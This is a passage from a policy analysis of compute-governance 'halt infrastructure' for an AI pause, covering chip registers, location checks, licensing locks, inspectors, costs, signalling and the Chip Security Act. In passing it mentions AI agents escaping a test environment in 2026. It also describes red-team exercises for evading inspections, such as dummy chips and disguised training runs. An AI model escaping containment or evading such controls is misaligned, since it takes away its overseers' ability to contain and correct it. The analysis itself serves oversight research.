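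Most of the recruits would be data-centre technicians, network engineers and auditors. Many would come from the companies they would inspect, so the service would need rules on conflicts of interest. It could adapt its procedures from nuclear inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the IAEA's methods could offer AI governance.

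Some equipment, such as seals, cameras and chip readers, is simple. Power sensors and the shared cluster for rerunning jobs are harder, because each side will suspect that the other's devices are built for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the equipment, using the open designs and sample checks already suggested for locks. A government that designs its equipment alone and in secret may therefore have to start again when negotiations begin.

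Trial visits at home could begin at government supercomputing centres, where the owner is cooperative, and then move to commercial sites. They should include the exercises that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends, in which one team plays an adversary trying to evade verification. The team might install dummy chips, disguise a training run as customer traffic or leave a room off the plans. If the inspectors miss the deception, the government learns of the weakness before a rival can exploit it.

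Trial visits with a rival are the last step, and unofficial groups can sometimes act before governments do. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, though the two governments had no such arrangement.

An inspection service can be set up quickly if the politics are settled. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range missiles, in December 1987. The American government set up an inspection agency the following month, and its teams began work in July 1988. But they were mostly checking missiles and launchers, which are easier to recognise than a forbidden computation. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that serious work on AI verification must start at least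 a year, and perhaps a few years, before verification can operate at full scale.

### Why visits have to come at short notice

If inspectors visit every three months on a fixed date, an owner can break the rules for 30 days between visits and remove the evidence before the next one. Random visits prevent the owner from planning around them. The table assumes random visits and, generously, that inspectors always notice a violation if they arrive during one.

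| Average visits a year | Chance of catching a 7-day violation | Chance of catching a 30-day violation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 28% |
| 12 | 21% | 63% |
| 26 | 39% | 88% |

Twelve visits a year would need about 650 inspectors on the earlier assumptions and would still miss most week-long violations. A threshold cluster needs only a little over a day to break the limit. Visits therefore can't replace meters and cameras that run all the time. Ansari gives the same limitation for physical inspection.

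Inspecting at short notice protects physical evidence. A cluster of 50,000 H100s fills about 6,250 servers weighing some 130 kg each, or more than 800 tonnes. Removing them in a day would take a queue of lorries that a satellite or a neighbour might see. A computing job is much easier to hide, since the owner can stop it and delete the files within minutes of hearing that inspectors are coming. Inspectors who give 24 hours' notice can still expect to detect missing chips, dummies and broken seals, but they would need tamper-evident logs to find out about the job.

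Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry and only then named the site they wanted to see. The host had to get them there within nine hours.

Inspectors also need to be able to request access to undeclared sites. Six of the eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include such challenge inspections. A state might abuse these inspections by asking to see a building for reasons unrelated to AI. States may also be reluctant to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

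Ansari also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of hardware samples. The scheme's designers say this combination is not yet feasible. The high readiness grades therefore apply to individual visits, not to the full combination that rival governments would want.

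### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The signatories started building the monitoring system anyway. They had a head start because an international group of scientists had been working on the problem since 1976 and had run three large trials of shared seismic networks by 1995. The treaty's preparatory organisation began work in Vienna in late 1996, with a plan for 337 facilities in 89 countries. Of these, 170 are seismic stations, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 80 sample the air for radioactive material and 16 are laboratories. More than 300 were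 complete and certified by 2025, nearly three decades after work began.

The organisation's budget is now about $130 million a year. It has estimated the investment in the verification system at about $1 billion, but its annual budgets since 1997 total closer to $3 billion, so most of the money has gone on staff and running costs. The network was useful before it was finished. In 2006, when a little over half of it was complete, more than 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test.

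Hosting monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, or contributing to its budget, was weak evidence that a state would soon be bound by it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, yet the United States went on paying more than a fifth of the budget. China hosts stations but has not ratified the treaty. Russia said that it would keep its stations running after it withdrew its ratification.

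The cost helps to explain this. A fifth of $130 million is very little for the United States to pay, and in return it gets data on other countries' explosions and on earthquakes. By the test for building early, the price was low and the repurposing value high, so states with quite different plans for the treaty could all join.

A state's refusals were more informative. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for the organisation's preparations for on-site inspections, while continuing to pay for the monitoring stations. This showed fairly clearly that it did not expect to ratify the treaty. But it did not resume nuclear testing, so even this refusal reflected its attitude to the treaty rather than a plan to test. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries to have tested since 1996, never signed. Refusing to take part was therefore a better guide to whether a state would test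 than taking part, but an imperfect one, since many states that have not tested also stayed out for years.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect from a distance than AI training. A seismic station can pick up an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run gives off nothing that identifies it outside the data centre. The test-ban treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but none can take place until it is in force. Inspectors have only been able to practise, for instance in a five-week exercise in Jordan in 2014 with about 150 tonnes of equipment. Governments therefore built and used the remote monitoring early, but an AI pause would depend much more on inspections, which have never been carried out under the treaty. The number of seismic stations has also stayed much the same since 1996, while an AI inspectorate would have to keep up with a rapidly growing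 stock of chips.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty was still not in force in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, based on seismic readings taken far from the test site. Many seismologists thought these readings overstated the size of Soviet explosions, because the rock under the Kazakh test site transmits vibrations better than the rock in Nevada.

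The American and Soviet governments agreed in December 1987 to test their methods of measuring nuclear explosions together. Teams visited each other's sites in January 1988, and the foreign ministers signed a detailed agreement in May. Soviet technicians measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American technicians measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet side preferred seismic readings from farther away.

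The results supported the seismologists who thought the Soviet Union had been keeping to the limit. Negotiators used the experience to write new inspection rules, which the two presidents signed in June 1990. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

Each side learned that the other would let foreign technicians work beside a live nuclear device at a secret site. This was a much stronger signal of openness than hosting a seismic station, because the visits exposed each side to a rival and had no other use that could make up for it. They did not show that either side would stop testing. The treaty allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons. Moscow hoped the talks would lead to a complete ban, but the Reagan administration did not want one, and American tests continued until 1992. The Soviet Union had given better evidence of its willingness to stop when it halted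 its own tests for 18 months from 1985 without any inspections, although many in Washington dismissed the halt as propaganda.

In an AI version, each government would offer one data centre and run a training job whose size only the host knew, alongside ordinary customer work. The visitors would bring their own meters and estimate the job's size. Each side would learn how much computing its instruments could miss, and would have technicians who had already worked in the other's buildings.

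A joint experiment would still be a much less complete test than the one in 1988. An explosion happens once, at a known place, and its size is a single number that two independent methods can measure. Inspectors in a pause would have to follow a changing mix of computing jobs for years, in buildings that mostly belong to companies. Because the host chooses the site, the visitors would also get no practice at finding a site that a cheating government had left off its list.

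## Adding up the cost and how much of it is sunk

A government the size of the US government could probably build all four parts of halt infrastructure and run them for five years for $0.6 billion to $3.7 billion. This range comes from the budget below, which uses official figures for staff costs and assumptions for most other items. Even the higher figure is small compared with what AI companies spend on data centres. The larger burdens fall on chipmakers and data-centre owners, and on the politicians who would have to overrule them.

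### What the official estimates cover

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the American bill on tracking exported chips would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for about 10 more staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

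The $12 million covers paperwork and none of the chip tracking. Exporters would have to arrange the trackers, audits or signed statements themselves. The budget office leaves out what they would spend because exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and have no right to expect one, so a new licence condition does not legally count as a new mandate. The office does consider firms that need no licence but would have to answer BIS's questions, and it expects their costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold that federal law sets for mandates on business.

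BIS's own budget is a better guide to what inspectors would cost. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the bureau head's testimony to Congress, requests an increase in enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and in enforcement positions from 299 to 669. That is about $484,000 for each extra position, twice the budget office's figure, probably because it includes equipment, travel and overseas postings as well as pay. It also requests $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, or $308,000 each. *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) gives nearly the same rates, $469,000 for enforcement staff and $316,000 for engineers.

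### A five-year budget

The budget covers five years in which no pause happens. It assumes that the state has 300 data centres large enough to inspect, and that every part is fully staffed from the first year, which overstates the early costs. Administrators cost $240,000 a year in both cases. Engineers and inspectors cost $310,000 in the low case and $480,000 in the high one. The other assumptions are:

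- **Chip register:** 30 staff and a $10 million database in the low case, or 150 staff and a $50 million database in the high case. The 10 people in the budget office's estimate would handle only exports.
- **Location verification:** 50 landmarks or 400, enough in the high case to put one inside every large site. Each costs $100,000 to install and $50,000 a year to run. Either 50 or 200 engineers spend two years on the firmware, and 10 or 50 staff follow up failed checks.
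- **Licensing lock:** 100 engineers for two years, or 500 for four. The licensing body has 20 or 200 staff, who spend the first years building and testing the system.
- **Inspectors:** 216 people visiting each site four times a year, or 650 visiting twelve times, with $100,000 or $1 million of equipment per site.

| Part | One-off cost | Yearly cost | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | $10M to $50M | $7M to $36M | $46M to $230M |
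| Location verification | $36M to $232M | $5M to $32M | $61M to $392M |
| Licensing lock | $62M to $960M | $5M to $48M | $86M to $1,200M |
| Inspectors | $30M to $300M | $67M to $312M | $365M to $1,860M |
| Total | $138M to $1,542M | $84M to $428M | $560M to $3,700M |

Only the staff rates come from official documents. The headcounts and the prices of databases, landmarks and equipment are guesses, and a chipmaker's engineers may well earn more than the government's. The cost estimate for the lock has the widest range, with the high figure 14 times the low one, because the amount of work depends on how capable an attacker the lock has to withstand. The table leaves out the cost of manufacturing chips with locks in them.

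Inspectors account for about two thirds of the low total and half of the high one. They would also be hard to recruit at this speed, so a government could have the money for an inspectorate well before it had the staff. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. The 216 inspectors in the low case are more than the bureau added over those years, and the 650 in the high case are more than all its funded positions in 2024.

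### Checking the inspectors' figure

Nuclear and chemical inspectorates provide a check on the largest line in the table. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or about €12,200 for each of the roughly 14,000 days its inspectors spend in the field. At this rate, the 21,600 inspector-days in the low case would cost €264 million a year. The IAEA budgets at one euro to the dollar, and at that exchange rate the figure is about four times the table's $67 million.

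Other ways of dividing up these budgets give lower answers. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications that year, which works out to at most about €57,000 each. At that rate, the 1,200 visits in the low case would cost about €69 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2025), approved €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and 210 inspections of industrial sites. That is €158,000 per inspection, or €190 million for 1,200. The €158,000 figure is too high, because the same money also pays for inspections of weapons facilities.

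The low figure for inspectors is therefore optimistic. The high figure is more than enough for four visits a year, even at the IAEA's rate of €12,200 a day, but not for twelve. Monthly visits at that rate would cost about €790 million a year and bring the five-year total for all four parts to around $6 billion. The IAEA's rate is probably a ceiling, because domestic inspectors would spend far less on travel than inspectors flying from Vienna.

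### Sorting the money by kind of cost

Much of the one-off spending is a reducible cost, because a pause would force the state to buy many of these things anyway. But a rival may reject equipment that the builder designed alone. The next table therefore assumes that half of the one-off spending on location checks, locks and inspection equipment is wasted, which makes it a sunk cost. A pause would offset the other half and the whole cost of the register's database. The yearly costs are installments.

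| Part | Sunk | Reducible | Installments over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | None | $10M to $50M | $36M to $180M |
| Location verification | $18M to $116M | $18M to $116M | $25M to $160M |
| Licensing lock | $31M to $480M | $31M to $480M | $24M to $240M |
| Inspectors | $15M to $150M | $15M to $150M | $335M to $1,560M |
| Total | $64M to $746M | $74M to $796M | $420M to $2,140M |
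| Share of budget, low and high | 11% and 20% | 13% and 22% | 75% and 58% |

Most of the budget consists of installments, the easiest part for a government to stop paying. BIS asked for $303 million for 2026, but Congress gave it $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Similarly, the IAEA's member states agreed to freeze its budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, although it had planned for prices to rise by 3.8% a year. Nearly a quarter of its planned verification spending for 2026 has no regular funding, while the amount of nuclear material it supervises keeps growing. A rival should therefore give little weight to a budget request and more to several years of payments, since each installment is a sunk cost once paid.

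The state may also recover some of the money without a pause. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. Kessler's figures make this plausible, since BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, well over twice the enforcement unit's budget. But fines are an unreliable source of income, since a single settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, was worth $252 million. Inspectors who check whether American companies are obeying a pause would also have nobody to fine until a pause began. The net cost of the halt infrastructure therefore falls as inspectors spend more of their time on smuggling.

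### Who pays

The state would pay for the register, the landmarks, the licensing body and the inspectors. Chipmakers would probably have to pay the engineers who write the firmware and design the locks. Those engineers would cost $93 million in the low case, or 17% of the total, and $1.15 billion in the high case, or 31%. Under the budget office's approach to export licences, an official estimate would include none of the chipmakers' spending.

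Nvidia's expenses strengthen the government's signal to its rival only if the government loses something too, either tax receipts because the company's profits fall or support because the company complains. A government that wanted the expense to count could pay for the lock itself, and the rival could then find the sum in a published budget. That would leave taxpayers worse off and give chipmakers less reason to find a cheap design.

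### Costs that appear in no budget

Owners would bear two further costs, both of which grow with computing power. The four largest American buyers, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose half of that buys AI chips. Petrie's lock circuits would take up about 0.5% of each chip. If the chips did 0.5% less work as a result, owners would lose about $1.8 billion of the value of each year's purchases. The loss would be smaller if designers could fit the circuits into otherwise wasted space on the chip.

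Delay costs about as much. A chip that waits a week for its registration, first licence or inspection loses roughly 0.5% of a four-year life. If every new chip waited that long, the loss would be about $1.7 billion a year. The two together are about eight times the yearly cost of the whole programme in the high case. The speed at which the register processes new chips therefore matters more to the total than the number of clerks it employs.

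Locks could also cost chipmakers sales, because foreign customers may hesitate to buy a chip that Washington can switch off. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that in January 2026 some analysts expected Nvidia to make as much as $30 billion in a year from the sales to China that the Trump administration planned to allow. The US government would have shared any loss, because President Trump had announced that it would receive 25% of the proceeds from Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). If locks had put off a tenth of the buyers, Nvidia would have lost $3 billion and the government $750 million, about what the high case costs in an average year.

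Those sales have since shrunk. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. At that rate, a tenth of the sales would be about $1 billion a year. Sales lost to other US restrictions, such as a ban on exporting Blackwell chips, are not a cost of halt infrastructure, although a government may be tempted to present them as one.

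### Whether so small a sum can signal anything

A $1 billion programme is about 0.14% of the $725 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The high case averages about 0.1% of that sum per year, and the low case would be hard for a rival to notice. BIS asked for a $215 million budget increase for 2027 alone, more than twice the low case's annual running cost. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* describes that increase as almost entirely for enforcement. An analyst in Beijing could easily mistake halt infrastructure on this scale for a slightly bigger campaign against smuggling.

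In Quek's experiment, reducible costs were the only small costs that made the threat more believable. The reducible part of the budget is therefore the most promising as a signal, but it is $796 million at most. A sincere builder that sees a 20% chance of a pause can expect to save only about $160 million.

For a state that builds halt infrastructure and means to use it, the larger saving is outside the budget. Without that infrastructure, the state might have to enforce a pause by shutting down its data centres entirely. If the chips in the earlier example sat idle for 60 days, they would lose about 4% of their useful life, worth $15 billion. Avoiding that loss is worth $3 billion in advance to a government that puts the chance of a pause at 20%, and nothing to one that does not intend to pause.

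These figures give a discouraging result in the separation test. Suppose the insincere builder values its rival's trust at $7 billion, about 1% of one year's spending by the four companies, because the rival might slow down for a few months, and the sincere builder values that trust at $5 billion. Ignoring any other uses for the tools, the insincere builder would spend up to $7 billion and the sincere one up to $8 billion, its $5 billion plus the $3 billion saving. A cost between $7 billion and $8 billion would separate them, but the infrastructure costs at most $3.7 billion, so both would build it.

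The numbers are invented, but most changes to them would leave the same problem, because halt infrastructure is cheap and a rival's slowdown could be worth a great deal. A government could raise the cost, for example by hiring twice as many inspectors, but in this example the cost would have to fall in the narrow range between $7 billion and $8 billion. A government's refusal to spend even the $84 million a year of the low case is better evidence of its intentions than its spending would be.

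### Political cost

CSET's definition of a costly signal includes political and reputational losses as well as money, and these losses may matter more for a pause. A finance ministry can easily spare $1 billion. A president who makes the country's most valuable companies register their chips, accept inspectors and install a lock that somebody else controls would use up political support, which is much harder to replace. Similarly, the joint nuclear tests of 1988 were a strong signal because of the access each side gave its rival, not the money spent.

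Political damage, unlike spending, could fall more heavily on an insincere builder than on a sincere one. A government that intends to keep racing needs its AI companies to cooperate, so a quarrel with them would hurt it more than it would hurt a government that is ready to pause. This is the best argument that early building can reveal a government's intentions, and it applies mainly to measures that restrict the builder's own companies.

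Measures aimed at foreigners face much less political opposition. Senator Elizabeth Warren has backed the idea of tagging any chip that leaves the United States, and leaders of both chambers of Congress have approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. A separate bill on export licences passed a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, although the White House's AI adviser opposed it. Legislators risk almost nothing by supporting measures like these, so their support is very weak evidence that they would be willing to pause. A register of data centres in Virginia or Texas would face different opponents, and much less of its support would come from people worried about China.

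It is also hard to tell how large the political cost to a government has really been. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, and Foster says the company never put this in writing. Within weeks, though, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. If Foster is right, Congress was overruling an objection that the company could have dropped, and the political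 cost of doing so was lower than the public dispute suggested.

An insincere government could also privately assure its companies that it will never use the locks, and so pass the same law as a sincere government with much less political damage. Companies that believed the assurance would have little reason to fight the law, so determined opposition to locks on domestic chips would be some evidence that the industry expects its government to use them. That evidence would be weak, since companies may also oppose locks because they fear hackers, lost foreign sales or a later government that is less friendly to them.

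## Other uses for the same tools, and what they do to the signal

Halt infrastructure is cheap enough that a government could justify most of it for reasons unrelated to a pause. It might want the same tools to enforce export controls, bargain over trade, watch its own companies, spy on a rival's data centres, or stop other countries' AI work while continuing its own. Each use adds to the repurposing value, and so gives an insincere builder a reason to build.

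Some uses damage the signal more than others. If sincere and insincere builders value a use equally, a builder must bear a higher cost to show it is sincere, but the signal can still work. If only insincere builders value the use, there may be no cost that would separate the two.

### Export control and the Chip Security Act

Congress has been working since 2025 on a law to track exported AI chips. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they were exported or moved within a foreign country. Licence holders would have had to report chips that turned up in the wrong place, reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could also have kept a record of the location and current user of every chip the bill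 covered.

Cotton's bill went further than tracking. It would have given Commerce a year to study additional mechanisms, including ways to verify what work a chip was doing and to change how a smuggled chip functioned, then two years to make any suitable ones compulsory. The bill's measures are early versions of a register, location checks and a lock, but the preamble cites diversion, theft and American competitiveness as the reasons for them. An analyst in Beijing would find most of the tools for enforcing a pause in the bill, but the stated reasons would fully explain them and have nothing to do with a pause.

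The House loosened these terms. An August 2025 amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year instead of 180 days. Another House Rules Committee draft let Commerce accept signals from the chips, periodic audits at the customer's site, or certificates from American-headquartered companies that they still controlled their chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes much of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the quoted clauses are clear enough to compare with Cotton's version.

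| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 | What a pause would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Mechanisms working before the pause starts |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Any one of about four, including audits and location signals | Checks that the rival can trust |
| Further mechanisms | Study within 1 year, then compulsory within 2 if suitable | Study within 2 years, then optional within 2 | A working lock |
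| Record of chips and users | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| Chips covered | Those sent abroad or moved within a foreign country | The same | Those at home as well |

If the committee's version became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. Chips might not need better mechanisms until the end of 2030, and Commerce could decide never to require them. Cotton's deadlines would have fallen in mid-2027 and at the end of 2029.

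The committee's version covers only chips sent abroad. It could help Washington find chips that had left a site in Malaysia, but it could not enforce a pause at home because it would provide no information about a cluster in Texas.

### How the Act reached the defence bill

The Act's supporters were open about their aims. According to Asianet Newsable, the bill was a response to a House committee's finding that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, endorsed the bill as a way to make export controls more effective (FDD Action, 2026).

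The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with smuggling. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Either way, no member recorded a vote against it.

Senate negotiators then attached the Act and two others to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China the equipment to make its own. In *Tech* (2026), Senator Jim Banks's office described significant opposition to all three in the technology industry. The plan was public by 15 July, two weeks before the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, so the letter cannot have prompted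 it.

The defence bill moved slowly. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version over its cost and military action involving Iran.

A scandal revived the chip bills in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted an affair with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. Sponsors from both parties cited the affair as a reason to pass their bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense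 bill* (2026). The White House had not endorsed any of the three bills.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last negotiator to agree to include the bills in the defence bill, according to people who spoke anonymously to Eastland. They said the bills had changed little. The negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but its deadlines and mechanisms could still differ from those in the committee's version.

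The Act gained support after a report on DeepSeek, a smuggling indictment and a spy scandal. An analyst in Beijing can follow that history in the newspapers, and nothing in it suggests that the sponsors were preparing for a pause.

### Fleet Intelligence

The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that tracking was "potentially infeasible" was weaker than it sounded. Even Cotton's stricter bill asked only for techniques that were feasible when the law took effect, so Commerce could not have required an impossible one. Nvidia had announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, three months before the association objected. Because Nvidia was already building something similar, it is also easier to believe Representative Bill Foster's account that the company privately called the Act's measures workable. But Newsroom America reports that Foster never asked why Nvidia was not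 adopting such tools voluntarily.

The public objection and the private assurance could both be honest if they were about different owners. A maker can easily track chips for a customer who installs its software, but an owner who wants to hide a chip will remove the software or disconnect the machine. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips.

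NVIDIA (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence in May as a way for customers to monitor and optimise large groups of chips. A small open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the last two come with a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the software cannot disable a chip, because Nvidia wanted to calm fears of a remote kill switch.

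Customers could at first ignore it, so Jacobs expected it to do little against smuggling. Nvidia then made it a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to testify to Congress in private, the company extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery but has disclosed no penalty for those who refuse.

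Like the Act, the requirement does not apply within the United States, so American neoclouds do not have to comply. It also leaves much of the checking to a private company. Huang had said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

BIS's budget request gives a rough idea of what export control is worth to a government with no interest in a pause. The bureau asked for $179 million more a year for enforcement, or about $900 million over five years. A register and location checks would cost between $107 million and $622 million over the same period. The comparison is loose, because the extra money would pay for enforcing controls on every kind of product, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to lead to very few additional penalties. Still, a third of the extra money would be almost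 three times the low estimate for the register and location checks together.

A government that builds these tools with no intention of pausing probably values export control a little more than one that would pause, because keeping chips from a rival helps to win the race that a pause would stop. Registering chips abroad and checking their location is therefore almost no evidence that a government would pause.

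### Trade leverage

A government can offer chips as a reward to countries that accept tracking. Cotton's bill stated the hope that security mechanisms would let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have advised Congress each year on where export controls could be relaxed for chips with these mechanisms.

If tracking persuaded Washington to approve an extra $10 billion of exports a year, and half of that were profit taxed at 21%, the Treasury would gain about $1 billion a year. That would pay for all four parts of halt infrastructure in the high case within four years.

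A licensing lock adds a threat to the reward, because a government that controls the licences for another country's chips could demand concessions on tariffs, military bases or anything else. That prospect may put buyers off.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares this risk to the effect of a law he voted for in 1998. After reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. He also says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

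The comparison fits locks better than location checks, which do not affect how well a chip works. Huawei's growth is a poor guide to what tracking would do to sales, because American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would have helped Huawei in any case. But the satellite case suggests that leverage shrinks as customers prepare for its use. Over five years, trade leverage could be worth several billion dollars to an insincere builder, or it could lose the builder money if the lock frightens away enough buyers. A sincere builder would value this leverage less, because it needs a lock that its rival will accept later.

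### Domestic surveillance

A domestic register and inspectors in the country's own data centres would be some of the best evidence that a government was preparing to pause, if surveillance at home did not also require them.

Fleet Intelligence's readings include how busy each chip is, how heavily it uses its memory and how quickly data moves between machines. An official could probably use them to tell which company was running a very large job and when it started and finished. They would not reveal anyone's conversation with a chatbot. Inspectors who read job logs, code and data would learn far more, including trade secrets and, at a cloud company, details of its customers' business.

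The strength of this signal depends on the government sending it. China already requires companies to register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so Washington could reasonably see a Chinese register of domestic chips as an extension of that control. The register would cost $230 million or less even at American prices, a small expense for a government that wanted to supervise its AI companies more closely.

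An American government would face stronger resistance. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls, and planned to keep copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. It gave up the plan within a few years, after public opposition and the discovery of a technical flaw. Congress would probably not pay for a domestic chip register just for surveillance. It might pay for one to monitor the largest training runs for safety, particularly after AI agents escaped a test environment in 2026, and a government could want that monitoring without wanting to stop anybody's training.

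The same measure is therefore better evidence of readiness to pause in Washington than it is in Beijing.

### Intelligence on a rival's data centres

Tracking software on exported chips could reveal information about other countries' data centres. American authorities could use legal powers to demand readings stored on Nvidia's cloud service, though Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

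China would have been an obvious target for monitoring. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. If each chip was about as powerful as an H100, together they could have filled 17 clusters at the threshold. If the chips had arrived with compulsory monitoring software, Washington could have learned how heavily two of China's largest technology companies were using them.

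Inspections would reveal more, because they would put the builder's staff inside the rival's buildings. The United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence. If regular access to Chinese AI sites is worth half of one percent of that, it is worth $500 million a year, more than the running costs of all four parts in the high case.

Mutual inspections would let each state see inside the other's data centres, and the state that is behind in AI would gain more from this. If American companies are ahead, Washington should allow for a larger intelligence motive in a Chinese offer of inspections than Beijing should in an American one. Sincere and insincere builders of these tools would both want the information, but an insincere one could also use it to compete during the pause.

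### A pause for everybody else

A government could use tools that cover only exported chips to make other countries stop while it carries on. Suppose Washington could refuse licences to every American chip abroad but not to chips at home. In a crisis it could switch off foreign clusters, call this an emergency pause and let American companies continue. It could do this without an agreement or its rival's trust.

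The Chip Security Act would supply only the location checks for this, but the lock could come later. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If those licences applied only abroad, Washington could use them to impose a pause on other countries.

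A one-sided pause would not work well against China, because much of China's computing power comes from Huawei chips, older American chips without locks, and smuggled chips. The lock would stop customers in allied and neutral countries more easily than it would stop China. China could still worry about the lock, because the chips its companies rent abroad might be locked.

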